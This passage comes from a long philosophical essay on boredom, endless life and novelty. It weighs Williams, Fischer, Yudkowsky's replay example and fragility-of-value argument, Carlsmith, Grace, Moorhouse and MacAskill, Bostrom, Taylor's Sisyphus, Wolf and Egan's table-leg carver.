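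Fischer returned to the subject in 2024 with the article "Why Immortality Could Be Good". Niagara University's *Noted Philosopher Discusses Pros and Cons of Living Forever* (2024) describes a lecture he gave that April in answer to the people he calls "Immortality Curmudgeons". According to the summary of *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), a podcast interview, he argues that life constantly offers new experiences and perspectives. He also prefers a greatly extended life to true immortality, because people could still choose to end an extended life. In Cave and Fischer, *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, a debate in book form, Stephen Cave takes the opposite side and counts boredom among the dilemmas facing anyone who hopes to live forever.

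Fischer's way out is the one Elina took. She became convinced that her life held nothing more for her, and she stopped taking the elixir. If a doctor had removed her boredom at 200, she might have kept taking the elixir long after she had lost everything she lived for, because nothing bothered her enough to make her stop and think. This is a practical form of Williams's worry, and it applies even to someone who doesn't care about awareness for its own sake.

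### When the operation would hide something

Williams's objection to removing boredom depends on his claim that an endless life would become poor. If Fischer, Bruckner or Tanyi and Karlander are right, a person's life may stay rich for thousands of years. The objection then has little force, because removing boredom would not conceal a poor life, but most people would also have little need to remove it.

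The exceptions are people who are bored although their lives are still rich, such as the child at the chess match and the man who finds every meal and conversation dull. They are missing something good, and relieving their boredom might help them see it. Someone who accepts everything Williams says about noticing could still support an operation for them.

But if Elina really had nothing left to live for, removing her boredom might be like giving morphine to a dying patient, which relieves the pain without treating the disease. Many people would accept the morphine, and they might also accept having their boredom removed. Williams's argument gives them good reason not to mistake removing boredom for a cure, but he would need a further argument to show that they should refuse it.

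## The case that a future without boredom would lose most of its value

Williams worried about a person who lives too long, whereas Yudkowsky worries about the whole future. In *Value is Fragile*, the mind that doesn't object to repetition has almost every other human value, and enough power to replay its one superb experience until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach.

In a later interview, Yudkowsky retold this replay example with an artificial superintelligence as the mind. It takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilisations of people who all have the most exciting experience possible, again and again. He grants that the experience is a fine one and that people today would think it well worth having once, and he objects only to the endless repetition.

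The doctor offers to change the woman at the lake, who would then decide how to live, whereas Yudkowsky's machine decides for everyone. Her lake days would also be much less alike than the replays, since her friends would have new things to tell her at lunch. To match the replays, they would have to say the same words every day and she would have to give the same answers.

### Which repetitions should be boring

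Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* puts boredom on a short list of human qualities with sympathy and consciousness. He thinks a future missing any one of these three would lose most of its expected value. But he doesn't want people to tire of every repetition, and he is describing how boredom should work in the long run rather than how it works now.

He exempts basic processes such as breathing and cell division, because nobody could avoid repeating them and more interesting activities depend on them. He also exempts very general activities such as thinking, which allow an immense range of particular thoughts and are part of who a person is. If a physicist got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and started believing whatever she read on an internet forum, she would stop discovering anything.

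He thinks people should look for novelty in the mid-level things that remain, such as games and theories. A screen of random static wouldn't count as novel, even though it never repeats itself, because nobody learns anything by watching it.

Readers of the essay found the boundaries less clear than this. One suggested that people don't get bored with anything they do without thinking, as a means to something else. That would explain why experienced drivers don't tire of changing gear, although driving is far more complicated than breathing. Another pointed out that people sometimes want to avoid getting bored with things in the middle range, such as sexual fidelity.

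Yudkowsky could reply that a marriage is a very general activity, since it leaves room for thousands of different evenings. But a man who has fished the same river every Sunday for fifty years could say the same about fishing. Levels of generality don't settle whether he ought to be bored. They do imply that exactly replaying a single moment would be bad, which is enough for the argument.

### The argument step by step

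Yudkowsky says that a full defence of his view would draw on most of what he had written by then, so *Value is Fragile* gives conclusions more often than reasons. The part about boredom can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People value new experiences and insights for their own sake.
2. They have good reason to go on doing so, even though evolution first gave them this desire as a means of exploring.
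3. A powerful mind that shared all their other values but not this one would find the best experience and repeat it without end.
4. A future of endless repetition would have very little of the value that the future could have had.
5. So a future made by such a mind would lose most of its value.

The unpleasant feeling of boredom appears nowhere in these steps, which concern only the value.

### Do people want novelty for its own sake?

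An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that Yudkowsky was describing his own idea of boredom rather than the human one. The commenter was apparently the economist Robin Hanson, since later replies call him Robin. He observed that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. He thought that when they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn anything.

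Another reader replied that these people's lives probably change more than they seem to from outside. A salesman who uses the same pitch for thirty years still meets new customers, and he might find it unbearable to have the same conversation with the same customer every morning. Hanson's observation shows that many people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does, but not that they need none.

The experiments in which monkeys and people responded to novelty without any extra reward give the premise some support, but they involved only brief choices about what to look at. Someone can be curious about an unfamiliar picture and still be content to live in the same village forever.

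A better test would keep enjoyment from fading with repetition and measure how much of it a person would give up for something new. Suppose the woman no longer tires of the lake, so every day there gives her 10 units of enjoyment. A day in an unfamiliar valley would give her 8, and she knows it won't lead to anything better. If she goes anyway, the newness must be worth at least 2 units to her, but if she wouldn't go even for 9.9, she hardly values newness.

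Readers of the replay example can't easily run this test, because they imagine living through the same moment for the thousandth time and being sick of it, although nobody in the example is. Their horror may be a reaction to boredom that they added themselves. To find out whether they value novelty itself, they have to judge a repetition that the people in it enjoy every time.

Some people who have thought carefully about such a future don't mind it. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that a fair number of people, including several of his friends, endorse repeating the best experience over and over, though he admits that he moves in unusual circles. If their view survives further reflection, the premise is true of many people but not everyone, and Yudkowsky can't simply call novelty a human value.

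### Films and strangers

For the next premise, Yudkowsky relies on his comparison with sex and birth control. People can likewise go on valuing discovery after machines have taken over its useful part. The comparison shows that a value's origin doesn't discredit it, but not that the value is worth keeping. People also evolved a readiness to hate outsiders, and many would be glad to lose it. They must decide which inherited desires to keep on some basis other than their origin.

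Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made this problem harder for Yudkowsky by comparing boredom with scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a large number of people than about a few. Dai asks how much someone would pay to see a film once and to see it 100 times, and how much they would pay to save one stranger's life and to save 100. Most people would pay far less than 100 times as much in either case. Yudkowsky regards their boredom with the film as a gift from evolution, but he thinks they are making a mistake about the strangers and should multiply the value of one life by the number of lives saved.

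Dai concludes that anyone who argues for counting every life equally, regardless of our feelings, should check that the same argument doesn't also imply that we should ignore our boredom. He doesn't conclude that people should watch films 100 times.

Some readers thought the comparison unfair because the film is the same every time, while the strangers are different people. One suggested comparing the repeat viewings with saving the same accident-prone man 100 times. Another thought the difference lay in the starting point. Suppose the value of having seen a film *n* times and the value of *n* people being alive both grow with the square root of *n*. Then 100 viewings are worth only 10 times as much as one. But about 8 billion people are already alive, and the square root rises in almost a straight line between 8 billion and 8 billion plus 100, so saving 100 people is worth almost exactly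 100 times as much as saving one.

Another, simpler reply is that the hundredth viewing of a film is worth less because the viewer enjoys it less, while the hundredth stranger wants to live as much as the first. This defends ordinary boredom well, but it doesn't apply to the replay example, where every repetition is as enjoyable as the first.

Suppose a million people each spend the same perfect afternoon, unaware of one another. The last person enjoys it as much as the first. If a doctor cured a million identical headaches, nobody would say the last cure hardly mattered because the others had been just like it. Saying this about the last afternoon seems to be the mistake that Yudkowsky finds in people who care too little about large numbers.

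He could answer that variety is a good of the future as a whole, in addition to what each afternoon is worth to the person who has it. That is reasonable, and many people feel something similar about the loss of a language or a species. But on this view, a future of identical afternoons would still contain a million good afternoons. It would lack an important extra good, which is a weaker claim than that it would lose most of its value.

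### Would the machine repeat a single moment?

The machine in the replay example keeps all the other human values. At the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky lists things most readers would prefer to a universe full of paperclips, including learning, discovery and free choice. Someone who watches a scientific discovery a second time learns nothing, so a machine that valued learning would seem to have a reason not to replay it.

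The machine could get round this by making a new person for every repetition. Each would work out the same theorem for herself and then be replaced by the next. Her learning would be as genuine as that of a schoolgirl who proves Pythagoras's theorem today, long after its first proof. So the machine might be able to preserve genuine learning and still repeat itself for ever. It is less clear whether it could do the same for every human value. Friendship, for example, takes years to develop, and no single moment can contain it.

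Readers who discussed the interview raised other doubts. One asked whether there was a single best moment, and whether a machine could be sure it had found it. Another wondered why the machine would choose the most exciting moment rather than the happiest or the most heroic. A third supposed it would choose the moment that scored highest on all the remaining values combined. If a thousand moments tied for first place, the machine would have no reason to prefer or avoid variety among them.

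In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why some ways of counting value lead to repetition. Suppose the value of the future is the sum of the values of its parts, and each part's value doesn't depend on what the others contain. Some arrangement must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as possible. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose customers will buy any amount of anything would earn the most by filling his shelves with the one product that earns most per metre.

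The size of the arrangement is left open. It might be a brief moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet with a history lasting ages. This matters a great deal to the replay example. If the machine repeated a whole planet's history, billions of people would live full and varied lives on each copy, and none would do the same thing twice unless they wanted to. An outside observer might regret that the second planet was so like the first, but few would call its history worthless. Yudkowsky makes his case look stronger by choosing a very small unit.

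### From less good to worthless

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky writes that a future without boredom would lose "most of the expected value". In *Value is Fragile*, he makes the stronger claim that it would be "null" and its loss nothing to mourn. A future could fall far short of the best possible one without being null, much as someone who wins a thousand pounds instead of a million still has a thousand pounds.

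To see how much the replayed future would lose, suppose that a future lasts for a million days, or about 2,700 years. There are 1,000 different kinds of day, and people enjoy each kind equally, at 10 units a day, without ever tiring of it. One future repeats a single kind of day throughout. The other divides the time equally among all 1,000 kinds and never has the same kind twice in a row. Several rules for counting repetition are possible:

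| How repetition counts | Value of the replayed future, as a share of the varied one |
|---|---|
| Only enjoyment counts | 100% |
| Each day that differs from the day before earns an extra 5 units | 67% |
| The value of a kind of day grows with the square root of how often it occurs | 3.2% |
| Only the first day of each kind counts | 0.1% |

The example doesn't support the claim that most value would be lost unless later repetitions are worth very little. Under the rule with the extra 5 units, variety matters quite a lot, but the replayed future still has two-thirds of the value of the varied one. Under the square-root rule it has only 3.2%, but that is still worth as much as 1,000 fresh days. Even if only the first day of each kind counts, the replayed future contains one very good day.

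Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a way to choose between such rules. They call one future more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and near-term human extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the worse one. Someone who accepts the square-root rule should therefore prefer a 1 in 30 chance of the varied future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the replayed future. Many people who dislike the replayed future would refuse that gamble, which suggests that they think the replayed future is less good but not almost worthless.

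The test is limited because people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of the two futures. They may hate risking a catastrophe, or believe that extinction would wrong everyone now alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that preferring a slim chance of the best future to a guarantee of a wonderful one seems bizarre. They still conclude that most plausible moral views lead to that preference, partly because the best use of the universe's resources could be vastly better than almost any other.

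They say that a future of nearly identical lives, each made as good as possible, could lose almost all its value if diversity is morally important. They suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A score near zero for any factor would then bring the whole value near zero, whereas in a sum, a high score for happiness could make up for a low score for diversity.

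They illustrate this with random scores between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is still 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others reaches only about 0.034, while the very best come close to 0.5. If value works like this, a single neglected factor can ruin a future that does well on all the others.

The model shows what would follow if variety multiplied the value of the other goods, but it can't show that variety does. Consciousness is a better candidate for that role. Yudkowsky also imagines a future in which machines make real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, and removing consciousness plausibly might remove everything else of value. A world without variety would still have people in it, and they would be enjoying their lives immensely. Removing variety may therefore make the future worse without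 removing everything else of value.

The varied future could instead be the one that loses most of its value. Suppose repetition doesn't reduce value, and the best experience is worth 1,000 units while the others average 10. People who chose variety would then give up 99% of the value they could have had. Anyone who argues that a small mistake about values can waste almost everything should worry about this mistake too. People who value novelty can't treat the varied future as the safe option, because it is safe only if repetition does reduce value.

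In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse notes that a future far better than the present might still reach only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value. He thinks it would be wrong to call such a future hollow, because its joy, freedom and discovery would all be real. The replayed future would have less freedom and discovery than the one he describes, but its joy would be real too. If a disaster were about to destroy it, most people would want the disaster prevented, which suggests that the loss would be worth mourning.

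Yudkowsky's own thought experiments make the same difficulty worse. He imagines aliens who get bored much sooner than people do. They might look at one day in one human life and see no point in looking at anyone else's. By their standard, human civilisation is already something like the replay example. People would say that the aliens had missed what was good about human lives, and the inhabitants of the replayed future could say the same about their critics. Yudkowsky can answer that he is judging by human standards because he has no others. But those standards also favour the people in the replayed future, since most humans think it good when others enjoy themselves.

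### How fragile is value?

Boredom is only one of Yudkowsky's illustrations of the fragility of value, his thesis that losing a single human value could ruin the future. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for this thesis is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which works well in ordinary use can fail when people start to aim at it.

Suppose a cook judges food by its sweetness. This works when he is choosing among the fruit in his kitchen, because ripe fruit is both sweeter and nicer than unripe fruit. But if he can make anything, and makes the sweetest thing possible, he will serve a bowl of syrup. In Carlsmith's terms, a slightly wrong goal may track the true one within a limited range, but a powerful optimiser searches far outside that range. The result that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better by the true goal than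 one picked at random.

The woman at the lake is a small example of this. While she still tired of things, she could pursue only enjoyment and still lead a varied life. Once the doctor removes her satiation, pursuing enjoyment no longer leads her to variety. A person who had never needed to care about variety for its own sake would then lose it without having chosen to.

Carlsmith doesn't think the general argument is airtight. He says anyone who relies on it needs to explain much more fully when and why the two goals lead to different outcomes. The replayed future is also far better than a random one. The machine in the example still has all the other human values, including pleasure, so it wouldn't fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips.

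In 2019, the researcher Katja Grace questioned the examples usually used to argue that value is fragile, in which a programmer tries to write down everything humans care about and forgets boredom entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learned what faces look like from many examples might get the details slightly wrong but would be unlikely to leave the nostrils out. A machine that learned human values in a similar way might give novelty somewhat less weight than people do, and the future it created might still be wonderful.

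In the woman's choice, suppose newness is worth 5 units to most people but a machine counts it as only 4. Both would choose an unfamiliar day worth 7 apart from its newness over a familiar day worth 10. They would disagree only about unfamiliar days worth between 5 and 6, which people would choose and the machine would skip. A machine that gave newness no value would skip every unfamiliar day worth less than 10. The replay example is therefore good evidence about deleting a value but weak evidence about getting one slightly wrong.

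Grace also thought the argument assumed a sudden takeover by a single machine. If power shifted more slowly, people could notice that their future was becoming repetitive and do something about it. That would help only if they still wanted variety by then, because otherwise they would not object.

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world "roughly valueless by human lights". He adds an exception for goals that give some real weight to exactly the right thing. If a machine devoted a tenth of the universe to the varied future people want and nine-tenths to replays, people would get at least a tenth of what they hoped for, provided value grows in proportion to resources.

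If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, a future designed by Carlsmith's friends who are happy with repetition would be nearly worthless to him, and his would be nearly worthless to them if they disagreed about some other detail. Carlsmith points out that anyone who follows this reasoning far enough will trust nobody but herself, and perhaps not even herself after a good book changes her mind. He doesn't draw that conclusion, and thinks many different people could make a future far better than one full of paperclips.

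Perhaps Yudkowsky and these friends would agree about boredom after enough thought. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. They might also share the future without agreeing. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* proposed something like this for people who love an endlessly repeatable racing game and people who always need a new and more complicated one. Each group would get half the resources, and the racers' half would last longer because their pleasures use less.

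The fragility of value doesn't imply that a good future is unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, makes this point by comparison with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Varied futures might be just as rare among the possible ones and still be easy enough to reach, as long as some of the people with power over the future continued to want variety.

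## Whether a life can be dull although nobody is bored

Nobody in Yudkowsky's replayed future is bored, so a critic who calls it dull must be judging something other than how its people feel. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom grants that people at technological maturity could eliminate the feeling of boredom, but he thinks their lives might still be boring. He uses the term "objective interestingness" for how interesting a life or activity is, regardless of how interested anyone feels.

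Whether people are bored is often a poor guide to whether something is dull. A tourist with a headache may be bored at Pompeii, but that doesn't make Pompeii less interesting. Someone who has taken certain drugs may spend an afternoon fascinated by a dull beige wall.

*God Mode is Boring*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a whole world like the afternoon at the wall. In "the Pod", 100,000 monks live in the deepest bliss that meditation can produce, and nothing happens. Average well-being is very high, but there is nothing to tell a story about. The essay contrasts the monks with the islanders of Aldous Huxley's last novel, *Island*, who are healthy and educated and have art.

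That is a weak reason to pity the monks. A happy marriage of fifty years may make a poor novel, and Bostrom remarks that interesting times are often horrible to live through. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer proposes a fairer version of the test, which is whether anyone could write a story set in Bostrom's utopia about lives that readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. He wasn't sure that he could. But this test still measures how a life looks to readers, whereas the woman at the lake has to decide whether her days would be too dull for her.

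### Why people value interesting things

Bostrom considers several explanations of why people value interestingness. One is the learning and exploration hypothesis, which attributes this value to an instinct to learn or a bias towards exploring. On this hypothesis, people seek out important new information and varied challenges because doing so gave their ancestors useful knowledge and skills. This resembles Danckert's account of boredom, but it explains why some activities attract people rather than why others make them uncomfortable.

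If the hypothesis is true, people first needed interesting things as a means to something else. Bostrom thinks such a value can become "intrinsified", meaning that people come to want for its own sake what they once wanted for its results. A girl may practise the violin because her parents pay her, and still play at 30 when nobody pays her. He compares such values to flywheels, the heavy wheels that keep an engine turning smoothly between bursts of power. A student who has come to love chemistry will keep working through a month when she can't see how it will ever be useful to her.

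At technological maturity, machines would make all the useful discoveries, so the engine would have stopped for good. The student could still love chemistry without it. Like Yudkowsky's comparison with birth control, the student's example explains how people could go on valuing interesting lives, but it doesn't show whether they should.

The hypothesis also suggests that objective interestingness might have to do with learning, in which case it depends partly on what the learner already knows. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom admits that his lectures will probably never give his students as much interest as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby who knows 50 words and learns 50 more doubles her vocabulary. An adult who knows 30,000 and learns 300 adds only 1% to hers, although she has learned six times as many words.

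Life is most interesting in early childhood if we measure it by the share of a person's knowledge that is new, and by the age of ten it is already well into decline. It may get better for decades if we instead measure the amount or sophistication of what a person learns. Bostrom suggests that adults may find some compensation in their greater sophistication. Anyone who claims that a very long life must become objectively dull should therefore say which measure they are using.

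### Sisyphus and the stone

The best-known example of a contented but apparently pointless life comes from Taylor's *The Meaning of Life* (1967). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor changes the details to find out what makes his life meaningless. If the stone were a pebble, or if Sisyphus had a different stone each time, his work would be just as pointless. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his work would have some meaning.

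Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones. The stone still rolls back and his efforts achieve nothing, but he now gets exactly what he wants, forever.

Taylor admits that the desire is irrational, and at first he says that the injection has added no meaning. He later decides that he dismissed this Sisyphus too quickly. If an ordinary Sisyphus, who hates the work, finally completed his temple, he would have nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls a picture of "infinite boredom". Taylor concludes that the meaning of life comes from within, from doing what one has the will to do. He says that birds that migrate across the globe each year would gain nothing from a cage with plenty of food.

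The comparison is unfair to the temple builder, because the gods have altered only the other man's mind. If they can make Sisyphus love rolling stones, they can make the builder love looking at his temple. Both men would then be content forever, and one of them would also have built a temple. Taylor could answer that building is better than looking, but he would then be conceding that something matters besides whether Sisyphus has what he wants.

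Taylor also writes that what counts is being able to begin "a new task, a new castle, a new bubble". Sisyphus never begins anything new, however much he enjoys himself. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, Taylor takes the stricter position that only creative lives are meaningful, so Sisyphus's life would lack meaning with or without the injection.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) accepts that Sisyphus is no longer bored but points out that his task is as futile as ever. On her view, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love what she does, it must be worth loving, and she must be able to do something about it or with it. The injection makes Sisyphus love his task but does not meet the other two conditions.

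Wolf can think of only two ways someone might find stone-rolling fulfilling. The drug may have given Sisyphus delusions, so he sees something in the work that isn't there. Or it may have dulled his intelligence and imagination, so he can't see how futile the work is or compare it with anything better. In either case he is worse off in at least one respect. Wolf doesn't insist that he is worse off overall, but she thinks even people who would rather he were happy may agree that it would be better still not to be Sisyphus.

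It seems Sisyphus could also see that his work is pointless and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy popping bubble wrap. Wolf would say that this is pleasure and not fulfilment, since to find something fulfilling is to see it as good in some independent way. She says the same of eating a ripe peach. If she is right, a drug could make Sisyphus happy without deluding him or making him stupid, but it would give him only endless fun without a mission, which is less than Taylor claims.

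The doctor's patient is more like the man with the bubble wrap. She doesn't need to have any false beliefs about her 9,000th swim. She also has friends and music, which Wolf would probably count as worth loving.

### Peer and the table legs

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), is a human mind running on a computer. He has carved 162,329 table legs, which fill a warehouse, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. At random intervals his "exoself", a program that manages his mind from outside, gives him a new vocation. Before woodwork he was a mathematician who contributed several results to group theory. Before that he wrote more than 300 comic operas, and before that he spent 67 years studying the human brain. He found each vocation completely absorbing at the time.

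Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty* and calls it "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one table leg if he had something to learn from it, but Peer can't learn anything from the 162,329th that he didn't learn from the others. Yudkowsky thinks that someone willing to edit himself to love such work might as well edit himself to love noughts and crosses. He adds that a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

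Several readers defended carving table legs. One imagined that the 89,402nd piece of wood might have something crawling in it and force Peer to rethink his theory of table legs. Another asked Yudkowsky to respect the simple pleasure of doing things without having to justify them as educational, and wondered why he wouldn't carve at least four legs to make a table.

A joiner who has made chairs for fifty years may have stopped learning from them long ago, but people sit on them. If Peer's table legs went to families who needed tables, his work would look much less sad, though it would be just as repetitive. Readers are disturbed partly because Peer is wasting his effort, and more novelty wouldn't fix that.

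Yudkowsky also reads the passage as a claim about the future, that after some group theory and a few operas there is nothing better left to do than carve table legs. Another commenter read it as saying that the exoself picks tasks at random, and woodwork happened to follow several harder ones. On that reading Peer's present work is dull but his life as a whole is not, since very few people have mastered neuroscience, opera and mathematics. A judgement about objective interestingness therefore depends on the period considered. For someone who lives for thousands of years, fifty years of carving table legs may count for no more than one dull day does in an ordinary life.

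### An endlessly renewable cup of tea

In his own, gentler example, Bostrom suggests that Shakespeare might stop being interesting after a few decades of study, but that a good cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, so Bostrom presumably wants readers to compare the two examples.

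| | Anything new? | Difficult? | Any worth besides the enjoyment? | Where the desire came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphus rolling stones | No | Yes | No | The gods injected it |
| Peer carving table legs | Hardly | Not by now | Very little | A program chose it at random |
| Someone drinking tea | No | No | No | Ordinary life |

Tea does no better than rolling stones on the first three tests, yet hardly anyone thinks a tea drinker has gone wrong. He would probably escape blame even if someone had put the desire into him. If a doctor had given him his taste for tea by injection, most people would find that odd, but few would think his afternoons had become pointless. If Sisyphus had asked the gods to inject him with a desire to roll stones, they would have respected his wishes, but the stone would still roll back. How someone came by a desire makes little difference to whether what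 he desires is dull, though it matters a great deal to whether anybody has wronged him.

The share of a life that an activity takes up explains more. At ten minutes a cup, 162,330 cups of tea take about three years, or 1.5% of a life of 200 years. Friends would worry about a man who drank tea for 16 hours a day. If Peer spends an hour on each leg and works eight hours a day, he has been carving for over 55 years and has done little else. Wolf makes a similar point about a woman who devotes her life to her goldfish. The fish's comfort may have some value, but not enough to justify so much of her time when she could be doing so many other things.

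People can also enjoy a cup of tea without thinking it is important, whereas Sisyphus, in Taylor's telling, feels that he has a mission. Astral Codex Ten expands Bostrom's example with a British aristocrat who reads the morning paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and opens a Jane Austen novel by the fire. His life isn't fascinating, but he is probably happy, and people don't usually say that his happiness is the wrong kind.

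The woman's favourite day is more like the aristocrat's than Peer's. It has several parts, and one of them, lunch with old friends, changes as long as the friends do. But repeating the day would take up her whole life, and Bostrom's tea drinker is not an example of that.

### What the hedonist denies

A hedonist thinks that this whole discussion has missed the point. If nobody feels that a life is dull, its dullness harms nobody:

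1. Something is bad for a person only if it makes her experiences less pleasant than they would otherwise have been.
2. Dullness that she never feels, in a life as pleasant as any other open to her, doesn't do this.
3. So such dullness isn't bad for her.

The qualification in the second premise matters because a hedonist can regret that the woman never tries kayaking if it would give her more pleasure than swimming. But the hedonist would regret only the missed pleasure, and would have nothing to regret if she enjoyed both equally.

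A hedonist can also explain why the conclusion seems wrong. Under the learning and exploration hypothesis, people evolved to be attracted to novelty and repelled by sameness, and they feel this even when judging somebody else's life. Their dislike of Peer's workshop would then be like the unease people feel on a glass floor they know is safe. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the dislike is mistaken, since evolution also explains why people enjoy pleasure, and the hedonist doesn't conclude that pleasure is worthless.

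Wolf gives the best answer to the hedonist by rejecting the first premise. She thinks people who want a meaningful life want it to *be* a certain way, and that they can't get this merely by feeling that they have it. She compares them to someone who wants not to be alone, who doesn't get what he wants by believing he has company.

Suppose a mother must choose between two futures for her daughter. In one, the daughter spends her life copying *War and Peace* by hand, an example from Wolf. In the other, she translates many different Russian novels. Both lives give her the same amount of enjoyment each day, she never tires of either, and other people benefit equally from both. A hedonist mother should have no preference. I suspect most mothers would choose the translator's life without hesitating.

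As with the replay example, they may be imagining a boredom that the copyist never feels. A better test is to raise the copyist's enjoyment to 11 units a day, then 12, and so on, until the mother changes her mind. If she changes it at 10.1, dullness is little more than a tie-breaker to her. If she changes it only at 20, she thinks dullness can outweigh half of all the pleasure in a life. Most people would probably switch somewhere between those two points, which would mean that unfelt dullness is a real loss to a person but enough extra happiness can make up for it.

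Wolf's argument supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Bostrom's critic of dull lives needs, because her main concern is worth, and a worthwhile life can be dull. She says that a life devoted to caring for a disabled partner can be meaningful, although a man who washes and feeds his wife every morning for thirty years may find little new in it. A confidence trickster's life may be fascinating without being worth much. Even if Wolf is right that a life can lack something its owner doesn't miss, she still has to show that this can be true of interestingness.

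After considering why goldfish, Sudoku puzzles and copying Tolstoy are poor sources of meaning, Wolf conjectures that an activity is better suited to give life meaning if it is useful, if it is challenging, or if it develops a person's powers. At technological maturity nothing a person did would be useful in the ordinary sense, because a machine could do it better. Meaning would then have to come mostly from challenge and development. Endless repetition removes both, since a task that someone has done 100,000 times no longer stretches her. If Wolf's conjecture is right, this connects dullness with a loss of meaning.

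She is equally modest about who decides what is worthwhile. She answers "No one in particular", and expects people to improve their judgements by comparing them with other people's. This would be hard in a civilisation that had edited everyone to love table legs, because nobody would disagree.

### Do interesting things run out?

Even people who want interesting lives may not be able to have them forever. Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence. He thinks it might stay at unprecedented levels for a decade or so, then gradually fall far below even the stagnant periods of recorded history. By then, somebody or something may already have made the most important discoveries, and only one generation can be the first to learn something like the fact that species evolve.

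He expects a similar decline within a single life. Each year adds less that is new, and he thinks diminishing returns would set in quite quickly. The two declines are separate, though, because a girl born a thousand years after the last great discovery could still be astonished by evolution when she heard about it at school.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom compares the period after the peak to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules, so that there is sameness at one level and endless novelty at others. If a kaleidoscope has 20 pieces of glass, and each can lie in 10 positions, it can show 10<sup>20</sup> patterns. At one pattern a second, seeing them all would take about three trillion years. That is comforting, but the comparison has limits, because most people feel after ten minutes that they know what a kaleidoscope does.

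Some critics think Bostrom's forecast of a decline is false. They argue that every new idea combines older ones, so each discovery adds to the stock of possible discoveries. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 ideas can form 499,500. They also point out that the outcome of some processes can be learned only by letting them run. This may be true of evolution and of cultures, so a complete theory of the basic laws would still leave plenty to find out. They add that, in the past, every solved problem has revealed new ones.

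Yudkowsky argues more carefully for optimism in *Complex Novelty*. He starts from the problem that learning is fun but uses up fun. A beginner learns several deep ideas from a first Rubik's Cube, such as parity and the use of a fixed sequence of moves to swap a few pieces without disturbing the rest. Solving a second scrambled cube is still enjoyable, but the beginner learns less from it, and little more from a 4×4×4 cube. This suggests that a cleverer mind, which learns faster, would run out of fun sooner.

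But a chimpanzee can't get any of these ideas from the cube. Greater intelligence makes some problems too easy to enjoy and brings others within reach. Yudkowsky thinks the second effect is larger. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size *N*, roughly as 2<sup>*N*</sup>. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as *N*<sup>2</sup>, he says, there would be far more than anyone could get through before moving on to a larger mind. He expects people to keep growing and to leave most of the pleasures of each level untried, and he thinks this is about as much tragedy as a better existence could need.

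He also offers an example from mathematics. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules and is always in one of *N* states. Some of these machines run for ever and others stop. The Busy Beaver number for *N* is the largest number of steps that any *N*-state machine takes before stopping, if it starts with a blank tape. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and one machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can work out the whole sequence. Unlike finding more digits of pi, finding more of these numbers will therefore eventually require new insights, however many have already been found.

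Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and anticipates the reply that nobody would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines. A commenter put it more sharply, saying that the *n*th random mathematical problem is no better than the *n*th table leg.

### Why endless truths may not be endlessly interesting

There are certainly infinitely many new truths to discover. Yudkowsky's example is that 845 times 109 is 92,105, which few people can have known before they read it, and there will always be another multiplication to do. But an optimist about interesting lives must show that the later discoveries remain worth making, and an endless supply of them doesn't show that.

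Suppose that a civilisation's first century of discovery is worth 100 units of interest, and each later century is worth 1% less than the one before. Its discoveries never end, but their total worth never exceeds 10,000 units. Now suppose instead that the second century is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total then grows without limit, but the thousandth century is worth only 0.1 units, and the infinite total would not make life interesting for someone born then. Life stays interesting only if each century's discoveries stay above some decent level, which is a much stronger claim than that they never stop.

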